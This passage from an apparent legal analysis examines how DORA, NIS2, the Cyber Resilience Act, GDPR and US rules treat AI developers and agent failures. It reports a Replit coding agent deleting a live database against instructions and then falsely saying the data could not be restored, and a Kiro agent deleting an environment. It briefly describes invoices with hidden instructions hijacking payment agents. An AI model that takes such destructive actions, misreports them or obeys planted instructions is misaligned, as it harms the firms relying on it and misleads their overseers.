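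The case for designating a developer is that banks may collectively depend on it in a way no single bank can see. According to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*, the European Central Bank has warned that AI concentrates the activities of banks and funds among a few American suppliers, and has described how an outage could spread. Each bank can plan for its own model to fail, but only an authority with every bank's register can tell whether many have chosen the same fallback.

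### What an overseer could do about a model

One of the three authorities becomes the "lead overseer" of each designated company. The overseer can demand documents, summon the company's representatives to explain them, and inspect its premises. If the company doesn't cooperate, the overseer must impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the company's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a developer with annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is about €550,000 a day, or €100 million in total.

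The overseer can also recommend changes, including some that a bank struggles to negotiate alone. DORA expressly allows recommendations on how a company rolls out updates and on the terms of its services. An overseer could therefore recommend that a developer announce model updates in advance and keep old versions available long enough for banks to investigate mistakes.

It is less clear whether the overseer could also recommend that a developer reduce its model's wrong answers. DORA includes the "quality" of services in the overseer's assessment, and a model that invents account numbers provides a poor service in any ordinary sense. But the word appears in a list with security, availability and continuity, so a developer could argue that it means only technical quality. The ordinary meaning seems better, because the criteria for designation also refer separately to the stability, continuity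 and quality of financial services.

A recommendation does not bind the developer, which has 60 days to accept it or explain why it won't. The daily penalties don't apply if it refuses, but the overseer can publish the developer's name if its explanation is inadequate. As a last resort, national authorities can order financial firms to suspend their use of the service or end their contracts. This would put pressure on the developer but also force banks to find another model, so the authorities must first consider the disruption and give firms time to adjust.

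The overseer's power is weaker still over companies outside the EU. WatersTechnology's *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* reports that risk managers at financial firms are unsure how much power EU regulators have over foreign technology companies. Their doubt has a basis in DORA, which lets an overseer inspect an office in San Francisco only if the company consents and the relevant US authority doesn't object. Otherwise, the overseer must work from the documents it has. An EU overseer also couldn't have reversed the US government's June 2026 order that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

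DORA already partly reaches some model developers. Authorities assess a corporate group's services together under DORA, so Google's cloud business brings the models it sells to banks through that cloud close to existing oversight. The European Supervisory Authorities said in July 2026 that they had questioned relevant designated companies about frontier AI and would include AI-related risks in their 2027 examinations. Because the statement focuses on attacks, these examinations may reveal little about mistakes that agents make without an attacker's involvement. Still, the authorities can question Google Cloud when it supplies a bank with a model, which they cannot do with OpenAI when a bank buys from it directly.

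### Critical third parties in the UK

In the UK, the Treasury can designate a supplier as critical if a failure in its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. UK law sets no percentage threshold, so the Treasury could designate an AI developer sooner than the EU authorities could.

The Treasury has already used this power, and in November 2026 it named five more companies, including BlackRock and Bloomberg, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Financial firms use these two for investment software and market data, so the regime extends beyond cloud companies.

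The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority jointly oversee the designated companies. They have stronger powers than an EU overseer because they can give the supplier directions and make rules that bind it directly, on matters such as testing and incident reports. Business Quarter reports that they signed a memorandum on cooperation with the European authorities in January 2026. A developer designated in both the UK and the EU could receive an order from the UK regulators and only a recommendation from the EU overseer about the same model.

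### When NIS2 covers a model developer

NIS2 has no category for AI companies, so it covers a developer only if its annexes list something else the developer does, most likely cloud computing. The directive defines cloud computing as a digital service that gives remote, on-demand access to a "scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources".

A hosted model fits that description well. A customer opens an account, sends requests at any time and pays for what it uses, while the developer shifts work between servers that thousands of customers share. The recitals count applications among computing resources and name software-as-a-service as a form of cloud computing. This weakens a possible objection from developers that they sell answers rather than computing power and that customers administer nothing. On the better reading, a developer of at least medium size that hosts its own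 model for EU customers falls under NIS2, and a large one is an essential entity.

How NIS2 classifies a developer depends on how it supplies its model. If it only publishes the weights for others to download, it provides no cloud service. If a cloud company hosts the model and sells access under its own name, that company is the cloud provider. A firm that installs and runs agents inside its customers' systems may count as a managed service provider, which NIS2 also lists.

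An AI developer might also fall under Annex II as a research organisation, meaning a body whose primary goal is applied research or experimental development for commercial use. A laboratory that has published a model but sells little could qualify. A company that earns billions from subscriptions would find it much harder to argue that research is still its primary goal.

A developer in scope has duties that cover its own systems and services. It must protect its servers, its customers' data and the model's weights against theft or tampering, limit the effect of an outage on customers, and have a process for handling vulnerabilities that outsiders report. The Commission's annex for cloud providers sets out these duties in more detail. The duties do not require the model to make sound decisions once a customer has given it access to a payment system.

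Enforcement also depends on where the developer has its main EU establishment, because cloud providers answer only to that country's authorities. Companies with no EU establishment must appoint a representative in a member state where they offer services. A developer therefore has one supervisor instead of 27, but delays in putting NIS2 into that country's law have a greater effect. The slowest countries include Ireland, where OpenAI's contracting company for European customers is based, and France, home of Mistral, the best-known European developer. If these companies have their main establishments there, a hospital in Munich may have NIS2 duties for an agent whose developer has none in force.

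### When an agent is a product

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, regulates manufacturers of "products with digital elements". Such products are hardware or software that connects to a device or network. The manufacturer is whoever sells them or gives them away commercially under its own name. The Act covers products that reach the market, so it doesn't apply to an agent that a bank builds solely for itself.

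A coding agent that programmers install on their laptops is clearly such a product. The model usually runs in a data centre, but the Act also covers "remote data processing" that the product needs to perform one of its functions, if the manufacturer designed the processing software or is responsible for it. The Act therefore covers both the agent and the model if the same company makes them.

When a customer uses the same model through a website, only web pages reach the customer's device, and the recitals leave cloud services of this kind to NIS2. But the developer can bring the hosted model into the Act by releasing a phone app that depends on it.

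If a small company sells an installed agent that calls another company's model, the small company is the manufacturer. It probably didn't design the model or take responsibility for its development, so the model is not part of its product. It must take care that components from other companies don't weaken the product's security, so it again depends on contracts with a much larger supplier.

| How the developer supplies the model | DORA designation | NIS2 | Cyber Resilience Act |
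|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, through a website or programming interface | Possible | Probably, as a cloud provider | Probably not |
| Hosted, behind the developer's own installed agent | Possible | Probably, for the hosted service | Yes, including the model |
| Hosted, behind another company's installed agent | Possible, as a subcontractor | Probably, as a cloud provider | Covers the agent, probably not the model |
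| Weights for download | Unlikely, without an ongoing service | Usually not | Unclear |

It is unclear whether the Act covers the last entry, because the Act defines software as computer code and weights are numbers. A download that includes the program for running the model looks more like software. Even then, the Act exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies as part of a commercial activity.

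### What manufacturers must do

Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. From that date, manufacturers must assess the security risks of a product, ship it with secure default settings, limit the damage an incident can do and provide security updates. They must normally handle vulnerabilities for at least five years. A developer can replace the model during that period as long as the product stays secure.

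The Act would directly help deployers by requiring that products be able to record relevant internal activity, including access to data and changes to it. A bank that buys an installed agent could then expect some of the logs it needs, although the Act doesn't specifically require a record of the model version or the documents the agent read.

The Act also requires manufacturers to sell products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". Read literally, this could keep most agents off the market, because text hidden in a document can hijack an agent, and this vulnerability is well known. The Act softens the requirement by tying it to the manufacturer's risk assessment and by adding "where applicable". A manufacturer could argue that an agent which asks a person before every payment leaves an attacker little to exploit. That argument would fail for an agent that reads strangers' emails and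 moves money without asking anyone.

Most manufacturers will be able to assess their own compliance. The Act requires stricter checks for products it classes as important. These include general-purpose voice assistants for the home, but not agents in general. A home assistant that sets timers could therefore face a stricter check than an agent that pays invoices.

### Reporting since September 2026

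The reporting duty started on 11 September 2026 and also covers products already on the market. An agent released in 2025 is therefore subject to it now, even though the design requirements don't yet apply.

Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents affecting the product's security to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA through a single platform. A vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission.

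| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available | Within a month of the fuller notification |

Manufacturers must also inform affected users, which may be the most useful part for a deployer. If the manufacturer of a bank's agent discovers an attack elsewhere, the bank should be told even if its contract doesn't require a warning. The Act's own fines, up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, apply only from December 2027, so for the first fifteen months the duty is binding but there is little to enforce it.

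### Whether bad judgement is a vulnerability

The Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. An agent that obeys instructions hidden in an invoice has such a weakness. If the manufacturer of an installed agent has reliable evidence that a fraudster has used this weakness to redirect a payment, it must report the vulnerability.

The Act doesn't settle how often a manufacturer must report its product's susceptibility to hidden instructions. If this counts as one vulnerability that the whole industry already knows, a manufacturer might report it only once. If every wording that works counts as a new vulnerability, the reports would never stop. A sensible middle course is to report a technique that repeatedly gets past the product's defences, since the manufacturer can fix it and other users can watch for it.

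Suppose instead that nobody attacks the agent and it pays a €900 surcharge because it misread an old email. The manufacturer would have no exploited vulnerability to report, because there is no malicious actor. The misreading shouldn't count as a vulnerability either. EU law defines "cyber threat" to include any circumstance that could harm a system's users, so the misleading email could count as a threat. But saying that the email "exploits" the agent's tendency to misread it stretches the word too far, and would turn every harmful software bug into a security flaw.

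An agent's bad judgement becomes a security matter when someone else can exploit it. For example, a dishonest supplier might notice that the agent accepts any difference below 5% and start adding 4.9% to every invoice. The supplier could reasonably argue that it broke into nothing and only sent invoices that the customer was free to reject, since the definition refers to exploiting a vulnerability "in a system" without the owner's permission. But the lack of a break-in doesn't settle the question, because a fraudster who hides instructions in an invoice also uses only an invoice.

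An event counts as a severe incident, even without an attacker, if it harms or could harm the product's ability to protect sensitive or important data or functions, or if it could introduce malicious code. If a coding agent deletes a company's customer database while tidying up files, the manufacturer could argue that the customer gave the agent permission to delete and that the product's protections worked as designed. That defence is plausible if the customer switched off every safeguard, but weak if the agent ignored a setting that should have made it ask first, because then a protection the manufacturer built into the product has failed.

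## Which agent failures count as reportable incidents

If a coding agent deletes a company's customer database, the company may have to report the loss, whatever the agent's manufacturer does. The EU's NIS2 and DORA and two US rules each define which incidents organisations must report. Under all of them, an event must count as an incident and be serious enough to report, and an agent's mistake can fail either test.

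### What NIS2 counts as an incident

The European Union's NIS2 directive defines an incident as "an event compromising the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality" of data, or of services that depend on a network and information system. NIS2 doesn't define those four terms, but in ordinary security usage, availability means that people can use the data when they need it, authenticity that it comes from its stated source, integrity that it is accurate and complete, and confidentiality that only authorized people can see it.

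An event can count as an incident under NIS2 even if no attacker caused it. The early warning that organisations send to the authorities must indicate, where applicable, whether they suspect a malicious act, which implies that some incidents have other causes. If a hospital's scheduling agent erases next week's list of operations, the hospital has had an incident even if the agent had permission to edit the list.

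A wrong entry is harder to classify than a missing one. If the agent books two operations in the same theatre at the same time, the list is available but incorrect, and nobody has tampered with it. The European Commission's implementing regulation for digital businesses covers DNS providers, which translate web addresses into the numbers computers use. They must report compromised data, except where a misconfiguration has made the data of a small number of domain names incorrect. That exception would be unnecessary if honest mistakes could never compromise data. The double booking is therefore probably an incident too, although the regulation doesn't bind hospitals.

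### When a NIS2 incident is significant

Organisations must report an incident only if it is significant. An incident is significant if it has caused, or is "capable of" causing, "severe operational disruption of the services ..." for the organisation. It is also significant if it has caused, or could cause, considerable damage to other people, financial or otherwise.

The words "capable of" make this test broad. If a nurse notices the double booking the evening before and moves one of the patients, nobody is harmed, but the hospital has still had an incident because the list was wrong. It may have to report the incident if the mistake could have caused considerable harm. The test is also broad on financial loss because, read literally, "severe" describes only the disruption, so any loss would be enough. A hospital could reasonably argue that NIS2 requires a "significant impact" on its services,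 which a €50 loss does not have.

NIS2 itself gives hospitals no figures, although national rules may. The implementing regulation does give figures to cloud companies, managed service providers and other digital businesses. For them, an incident is significant if it meets any one of these conditions:

- It has caused, or could cause, a direct loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of the previous year's turnover, whichever is lower.
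- It has caused, or could cause, a death or considerable damage to someone's health.
- It has leaked trade secrets, or could do so.
- It involves a successful and apparently malicious break-in that could severely disrupt operations.
- It exceeds the limits on outages and damaged data for that type of company.

Only the criterion on break-ins always requires a suspected attacker. A recital describes the criteria as exhaustive, so a cloud company has no duty under NIS2 to report an incident that meets none of them, even if its agent behaved very strangely.

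### What DORA counts as an incident

Under the European Union's DORA, an "ICT-related incident" is an event that the financial firm did not plan, that "compromises the security of the network and information systems", and that harms its data or services. An agent's error easily counts as unplanned because the firm didn't plan it, even though the agent may have planned every step that led to it.

The security condition is more difficult. If an insurer's agent pays the same claim twice while working normally, the insurer could argue that nothing has compromised its systems. DORA's definition of ICT risk mentions operations and processes as well as systems, but its definition of an incident omits the first two. The best counterargument is that DORA takes its definition of security from NIS2, where it means the ability to resist "any event" that may compromise data or services. If the second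 payment damages the integrity of the insurer's records, its systems have failed to resist such an event. Whether the insurer must report the error therefore depends on how the law is interpreted.

Banks, payment institutions, electronic money institutions and account information services can rely less on this argument, because DORA also requires them to report major payment-related incidents, "whether ICT-related or not". A payment-related incident only has to harm payment data or payment services, so a bank whose agent pays customers' bills twice has had one even if its security was not compromised.

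Firms must record all their ICT-related incidents but report only major ones. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), an incident is major if it affects critical services and either involves a malicious break-in that may lead to data losses or passes at least two of six thresholds. Critical services include systems that support a critical or important function and financial services that require authorisation. An incident can therefore be major even if no attacker was involved.

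### A bank's agent that pays twice

Suppose a bank's payment agent, using its own valid credentials, sends some customers' payments twice. There is no attacker. The mistake affects 6,000 of the service's 400,000 clients. The bank stops the service for 90 minutes and loses €180,000.

This is a payment-related incident, and it affects critical services because banks need authorisation to provide payment services. Whether it is major depends on the thresholds. The table is for a hypothetical case in which the duplicates amount to 3% of a normal day's payments by number and value, the bank resolves the incident the same day, and the effects stay in one country.

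| Threshold | This case | Passed? |
|---|---|---|
| Clients and transactions: more than 10% of the service's clients, more than 100,000 clients, more than 30% of financial counterparts, more than 10% of daily transactions by number or value, or any especially relevant client | 1.5% of clients and 3% of transactions; no counterparts or especially relevant clients | No |
| Reputation: media coverage, repeated complaints from different clients, likely failure to meet regulatory requirements, or a material loss of clients | None so far | No |
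| Time: an incident longer than 24 hours, or more than 2 hours of downtime for a critical or important function | Resolved the same day, with 90 minutes of downtime | No |
| Geography: an impact in at least two member states | One country | No |
| Data losses: damage to data that harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements | Duplicate entries | Disputed |
| Cost: more than €100,000 | €180,000 | Yes |

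The bank has passed one threshold but must pass two before the incident is reportable. Getting money back wouldn't change this, because the European Commission's regulation makes firms count losses before any recoveries. If the recipients returned €150,000, the bank would still count a loss of €180,000.

The bank must therefore report the incident to its supervisor only if the duplicate entries count as a data loss. In that case, it must also tell its clients about the incident and what it has done to limit the harm, because that duty applies to major incidents that affect clients' financial interests.

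### Whether authorised entries can damage integrity

Under the regulation, an incident affects integrity if it causes "non-authorised modification of data that has rendered it inaccurate or incomplete". The bank could argue that its agent had permission to create payments and passed every access check, so each entry was authorised. It could add that the ledger is accurate, because the bank did pay twice and the ledger shows both payments.

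The reply to the first argument is that permission to make payments does not cover every possible payment. EU payment law treats a payment as authorised only if the payer has consented to it, and these clients consented to one payment each. The regulation also refers separately to unauthorised access, which suggests that a change can be "non-authorised" even if the access was proper. As for accuracy, the ledger correctly shows how much money left the bank, but the second payment order records an instruction the client never gave.

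This is the better reading, but the text doesn't settle the matter. The Commission's rules for DNS providers explicitly mention data that is incorrect because of misconfiguration. The DORA regulation instead uses "non-authorised", a term that security specialists normally associate with access rights, so a bank could reasonably infer that the Commission meant something narrower.

Damaged integrity meets the threshold only if it also harms the bank's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements. A bank that refunds everyone by the evening might deny both kinds of harm, but charging 6,000 people twice is hard to reconcile with the objectives of a payment business.

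### How small changes affect the result

In practice, the bank would often meet a second threshold, the one for reputation, without having to decide what integrity means. Repeated complaints from different clients are enough, and many of the 6,000 clients would probably complain. A single media report would also be enough.

Downtime can be longer than the period when the service was off. If the interruption leaves a queue of delayed payments, the bank must count downtime from the start of the incident until it has made the last delayed payment. Suppose the agent starts sending duplicates at 9:00, the bank stops the service from 9:30 to 11:00, and the queue clears at 11:20. Downtime is then 2 hours and 20 minutes, which exceeds the limit.

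An agent's unnoticed mistakes can also exceed the 24-hour limit. If the bank notices the duplicates on Wednesday but finds from its logs that they began on Monday, the incident's duration runs from Monday.

Affected clients include anyone who couldn't use the service, as well as those who paid twice. If more than 40,000 clients tried to pay while the service was off, the bank would pass the client threshold. Stopping a faulty agent is usually the right response, but it can make a minor incident reportable. The dispute about integrity therefore matters most for mistakes that a bank catches quickly and corrects before many people notice.

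### The same facts at a cloud company

A cloud company under NIS2 would apply a different test. Suppose its agent repeats the orders of 6,000 of its 400,000 users in the EU, the company takes the whole service offline for 90 minutes, and it loses €180,000. Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, an incident is significant if it makes a cloud service completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes. The company must therefore report the incident because of the outage alone, without considering integrity or meeting a second threshold.

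If the company keeps the service running for everyone except the 6,000, it is less clear whether it must report the incident. Limited availability counts only if it affects more than 5% of EU users (20,000 for this company), or more than a million of them, for over an hour. The 5% threshold also applies to damaged data when nobody suspects an attack. If the company suspects a malicious act, damage to any user's data can be enough.

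The company's actual loss is below €500,000. But a lower limit applies if 5% of turnover is less than that, so a company with turnover below €3.6 million would have to report a loss of €180,000.

The company must also consider how much the incident could have cost. It lost an average of €30 per affected user, so the same mistake across all 400,000 users would have cost €12 million. The incident was arguably capable of causing that larger loss if the agent was stopped only because an employee happened to notice the mistake, but it was not if a built-in limit stopped the agent after 6,000 orders. DORA's cost threshold is narrower because it covers only losses that a firm has suffered or is likely to suffer.

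### The two US rules

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires listed companies in any industry to disclose material cybersecurity incidents under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, which companies use to announce important events. According to Gerding (2023), then a senior SEC official, a company must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, so a €180,000 loss would rarely qualify at a large bank.

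The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as an "unauthorized occurrence" on or through a company's information systems that jeopardises the systems or the information in them. The SEC's explanation of the rule treats accidents as unauthorised, such as when a company exposes customer data by mistake, so an agent's accidental deletion of a database could qualify. A duplicate payment by an agent is less certain to qualify, because the company could call it an ordinary business error made through an approved channel.

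Jenner & Block's *SEC Adopts Rules on Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance and Incident Disclosure* explains that a series of related intrusions can trigger the SEC's Item 1.05 even if each one is immaterial. The SEC's definition of an incident refers to related "unauthorized occurrences", so the same reasoning could apply to hundreds of similar mistakes by one agent.

US banks must also notify their federal regulator of serious incidents under the OCC, Federal Reserve Board and FDIC's *Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers* (2021). The regulators define a computer-security incident as an occurrence that results in "actual harm to the confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of a system or its information. They expressly mention non-malicious software failures and staff errors as causes, so an incident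 does not require an attacker.

A bank must notify its regulator of an incident that has materially disrupted or degraded its operations, or is reasonably likely to do so. This duty applies only if the disruption affects the bank's ability to serve a material portion of its customers, threatens a material loss in a line of business, or endangers US financial stability. A mistake that affected 1.5% of customers and stopped payments for 90 minutes would probably not qualify. A supplier that hosts the agent must warn the bank about an incident that has materially disrupted or degraded the service for at least four hours, or is reasonably likely to. The word "degrade" could cover an agent that keeps running but makes many mistakes.

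| Rule | Is an attacker or unauthorised access necessary? | When is an incident reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | No | Actual or possible severe disruption, financial loss or considerable harm to others; fixed criteria for digital businesses |
| DORA | No, but a malicious break-in can be enough without any threshold | Critical services affected, plus two of six thresholds |
| SEC Item 1.05 | The occurrence must be unauthorised, but it can be accidental | Material to investors |
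| US bank rule | No | Actual or reasonably likely material disruption |

### Two failures from 2025

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, described on X how Replit's coding agent had deleted his live database after he told it to make no further changes. The agent also reported that he couldn't restore the data, but he was able to. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would keep test databases separate from live ones.

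A small private business like this one has no reporting duty under any of the four rules, and the public learned of the deletion because Lemkin chose to describe it. At a bank, the same failure would be easier to classify than a duplicate payment. DORA's rules on availability cover data that an incident makes "temporarily or permanently inaccessible or unusable", whether or not anyone authorised the change. If the loss harmed the bank's business objectives, it would meet the threshold for data losses, but it would have to meet one more threshold before the bank had to report it.

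The agent's false report about recovery would also matter to the bank, which could classify the incident wrongly if it relied on that report. Firms often have to estimate an incident's duration and cost before they know the final figures.

The other failure happened at Amazon Web Services in December 2025. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour interruption after choosing to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon replied that the interruption affected only one service that customers use to examine their costs, in part of mainland China, and blamed an employee's misconfigured access rights rather than AI.

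If this had happened to users in the EU, Amazon's duty to report would depend on whether the cost tool is a cloud service in its own right. If it is, Amazon would have to report the outage, because 13 hours is far above the 30-minute limit. If the tool is only one function of a larger service, the larger service had limited availability, and Amazon would have to report it only if it affected enough users. Under the implementing regulation's recitals, a service has limited availability when some of its functions are missing, but the recitals don't explain how to tell a function from a service.

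Amazon's disagreement with the newspaper about the cause would not affect this duty, because NIS2's outage thresholds apply whatever the cause. The disagreement would matter for the final report, which must identify the likely root cause. That report could include both the agent's decision and the employee's mistake, since Kiro couldn't have deleted the environment without access to it.

### Harmful acts within an agent's permissions

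Some failures don't meet these tests because the organisation gave the agent too much access. Suppose a bank lets its invoice agent read the whole customer archive, and the agent opens 10,000 private letters that it doesn't need. Under the DORA regulation, an incident affects confidentiality if data reaches "an unauthorised party or system". The bank authorised the agent, so it can argue that confidentiality wasn't affected. If the bank had blocked access to the letters and the agent had got round the block, opening them would have been a breach of confidentiality.

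The bank's excessive permissions may still violate its duty to limit access, and data protection law may apply. But a supervisor who relies on incident reports won't learn about the problem. The result changes if the agent sends the letters to an outside tool the bank never approved, because an unauthorised party has then received them.

### Near misses

NIS2 defines a near miss as an event that could have compromised data or services but didn't, whether or not someone stepped in to prevent it. If the scheduling agent proposes to cancel every operation on Thursday and a nurse rejects the proposal, the hospital may report the near miss but doesn't have to. Organisations outside the scope of NIS2 may also report near misses, and reporting voluntarily doesn't place additional duties on any organisation.

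The same mistake can be a near miss or a significant incident, depending mainly on whether the agent needed approval before it changed the list. If it cancelled the operations without needing approval, it has compromised the hospital's data even if the nurse restores the list a minute later, and the hospital must consider whether the event could have caused considerable harm.

DORA has no category for near misses. Firms may voluntarily report a "significant cyber threat", but the threat must have a high probability of materialising, and the assessment considers attackers' capabilities and intentions where known. An agent's tendency to make duplicate payments fits these criteria poorly. If a manager stops a batch of 50,000 duplicate payments, DORA doesn't require the bank to report the event, even though the bank has learned something important about the agent.

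### Small errors and harm to outsiders

Both EU laws have rules for mistakes that recur within one organisation. Under DORA, incidents count as one if they happen at least twice in six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the test for a major incident. Most firms must check for these every month. For digital businesses under NIS2, recurring incidents count together only if their combined financial loss exceeds the reporting threshold.

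It is hard to decide which of an agent's mistakes have the same cause. If an agent misreads a surcharge in March and a due date in April, the bank could record two narrow causes, which would keep the incidents separate, or record both as "model error", a category that could combine almost everything the agent gets wrong. A sensible test is whether one repair would have prevented both mistakes.

Neither law adds up losses across organisations. Suppose a model update makes payment agents at 200 banks slightly less accurate, and each bank loses €20,000. The total is €4 million, but each bank is far below DORA's cost threshold and may not meet any of the others. The model's developer might not have to report the problem either, even if it counts as a cloud provider, because its service never stopped. It would have to report compromised data if more than 5% of its EU users were affected, but that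 rule applies only if the model's wrong answers count as compromised data.

An agent failure that harms only outsiders may also fall outside the reporting duty. Suppose a food wholesaler's agent checks a small supplier's website so often that the site crashes. The crash fits NIS2's definition of an incident, which isn't limited to the organisation's own systems. But the wholesaler must report only incidents that significantly affect the provision of its own services, and the crash doesn't affect those. The supplier would have to report the crash only if NIS2 covers the supplier too and the crash is significant.

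DORA similarly requires a bank to count clients, financial counterparts and any beneficiaries named in a client's contract, but not everyone else its agent harms. If the agent wrongly tells a landlord that a tenant's payment has failed, the tenant may count as a client, but the landlord usually doesn't. Harm to outsiders could still meet the reputational threshold if it gets enough media coverage, so a bank is more likely to report such harm when the press covers it.

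### Whether wider triggers would flood the authorities

Regulators have good reasons to be cautious about requiring reports on near misses and smaller errors. The US bank regulators' proposed rule covered potential harm and violations of a bank's own policies, and most commenters on its definitions found them too broad, according to the OCC, Federal Reserve Board and FDIC. JD Supra explains that the regulators then limited the definition to actual harm and removed policy violations to avoid "unnecessarily difficult or time-consuming reporting obligations". As a result, an agent that ignores its instructions but does no harm doesn't cause a computer-security incident under the final rule.

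The EU met similar objections. A&O Shearman's *EU digital providers under NIS2 get final implementing regulation on cybersecurity* reports that the Commission raised the thresholds for several types of company after consulting on a draft. A document from the Council of the EU records that many respondents to the consultation on DORA's test found it too complex. They also objected that reporting makes it harder for firms to manage an ongoing incident.

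These objections come largely from organisations that would have to report, so they are weak evidence about what authorities can handle. But the problem they describe is real. Financial firms already reported more than 3,000 major incidents in 2025. An agent that makes 1,000 decisions a day and gets one in 500 wrong would make more than 700 errors a year. If thousands of firms reported every such error within days, supervisors would struggle to find the few that mattered.

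This is a strong argument against reporting every error separately, but a weaker one against reporting totals. Each quarter, a bank could report how many wrong actions its agent completed, how many a person stopped, and which model version was running. Supervisors could then notice if error rates at 200 banks rose in the same week. NIS2 already has a channel for this kind of information, because national contact points send ENISA a quarterly summary that includes voluntarily reported near misses.

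Totals would be useful only if firms counted errors in the same way. One bank might count every payment that a manager rejects, and another only those that would have lost money. The authorities would therefore have to define a near miss for agents more precisely than NIS2 does. Firms that check their agents carefully would probably report more errors than firms that don't, so supervisors could not treat a high number as proof of poor control.

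Under DORA, financial firms must already record all their ICT-related incidents, including those too small to report. Supervisors can inspect these records, so they could start looking for agent failures there without a new law. But a bank that doesn't regard an agent's mistake as an ICT-related or payment-related incident may not record it at all.

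## Reporting deadlines, forms and authorities

An organisation that must report an agent's mistake usually has to do so before it knows the cause. NIS2 and DORA allow for this by requiring several reports, the first of which is short. If the mistake affects personal data, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may require a further report to a different authority. The GDPR applies to almost any organisation that handles personal data, including a clothing wholesaler that NIS2 and DORA don't cover.

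### When each clock starts

The deadlines come from Article 23 of the EU's NIS2 directive, Article 33 of the GDPR, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301*, which supplements DORA.

| Law | First report | Second report | Final report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Within 24 hours of becoming aware of the significant incident | Within 72 hours of becoming aware of it | Within one month of the second report | National incident response team (CSIRT) or cybersecurity authority |
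| DORA | Within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it | Within 72 hours of the first report | Within one month of the latest version of the second report | Financial supervisor |
| GDPR | Within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible | No fixed deadline; details can follow in stages | None | Data protection authority |

Suppose an employee at a bank notices at 9:00 on Tuesday that the payment agent has sent duplicate payments, and the bank classifies the incident as major at 14:00. Its first DORA report is due by 18:00. If it sends that report at 17:00, the second is due by 17:00 on Friday, even if nothing has changed. If the incident is also a personal data breach, the GDPR report is due by 9:00 on Friday.

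DORA's 24-hour limit for a first report doesn't apply if a bank takes longer than that to classify the incident as major. The report is then due four hours after classification, and the regulation sets no separate deadline for classifying incidents. A bank that spends three days debating whether duplicate payments damage the integrity of its data therefore gets more time than one that decides at once. But the bank must tell its supervisor when it detected the incident and when it classified it, so the supervisor can ask about the delay.

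Weekend deadlines also matter because agents run on weekends. An insurer whose deadline falls on a Sunday can normally wait until noon on the next working day, but a bank can do this only for its final report.

### When only an agent has noticed

Organisations increasingly use software to monitor other software. Suppose a hospital's monitoring agent detects at 2:00 on Saturday that the scheduling agent has erased next week's list of operations, and records this in a log that nobody reads until 8:00 on Monday. The hospital's NIS2 early warning is due by 2:00 on Sunday if the hospital became aware of the incident when the agent detected it, or by 8:00 on Tuesday if it became aware when someone read the log.

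None of the three laws defines "aware". The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, considers an organisation aware of a breach once it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that an incident has compromised personal data. The organisation may first investigate for a short period, during which it doesn't yet count as aware. The Board's guidelines concern only the GDPR, but they are a sensible starting point for interpreting the similar wording in NIS2 and DORA.

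They don't settle whether a person has to be certain. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/302* (2025) sets out DORA's reporting form, which contains evidence for both answers. The form lists "monitoring systems" among the ways a firm can discover an incident, alongside staff and clients. But its instructions for measuring an incident's duration distinguish the moment a firm detects an incident from the moment its logs record it. That distinction would make little sense if every log entry made the firm aware.

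On the better reading, an unread log entry does not start the reporting period. An alert that reaches an employee on duty should start the short investigation, even if the employee ignores it. The case for counting from Saturday is stronger if the hospital has authorised the monitoring agent to decide what is an incident, because the agent has then completed the hospital's own assessment. If that assessment did not count until an employee read it, an organisation could postpone its deadlines by taking people off the night shift.

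The Board reads the GDPR as obliging organisations to make sure they become aware of breaches in good time. Even if the reporting deadline is counted from Monday, the hospital could therefore report on time and still have broken this duty by leaving the alarm unread for two days.

### What each report must contain

The first NIS2 report need only be an early warning, in which the organisation states, where applicable, whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. The second gives an initial assessment of severity and impact. The final report describes the incident in detail and lists the measures taken and the type of threat or root cause "likely to have triggered" it. The CSIRT should respond to the early warning within 24 hours where possible, and must offer advice if the organisation asks for it. Reporting doesn't in itself increase the organisation's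 liability.

A GDPR report must cover the nature of the breach, the people and records affected, the likely consequences and the organisation's response, but the GDPR doesn't specifically require the cause. Its definition of a breach includes "accidental" alteration of data. An agent's mistaken overwriting of patients' appointments fits that wording more easily than DORA's "non-authorised modification". The event must still be a breach of security, but the Board's guidelines include incidents arising from an organisation's own internal processing.

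DORA's form is far more detailed, with 76 fields across the three reports. In the final report, a firm must choose one or more of five broad root causes: malicious actions, process failure, system failure, human error and external events. It then chooses from 28 narrower causes, some of which are divided further. None of the causes at any level mentions AI or a decision made by software.

### Where an agent's error belongs on the form

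The right entry for duplicate payments depends on which part of the story the bank regards as the cause.

| Cause of the duplicate payments | Closest entry on DORA's form |
|---|---|
| The agent misinterpreted a reply from the payment system | System failure: other |
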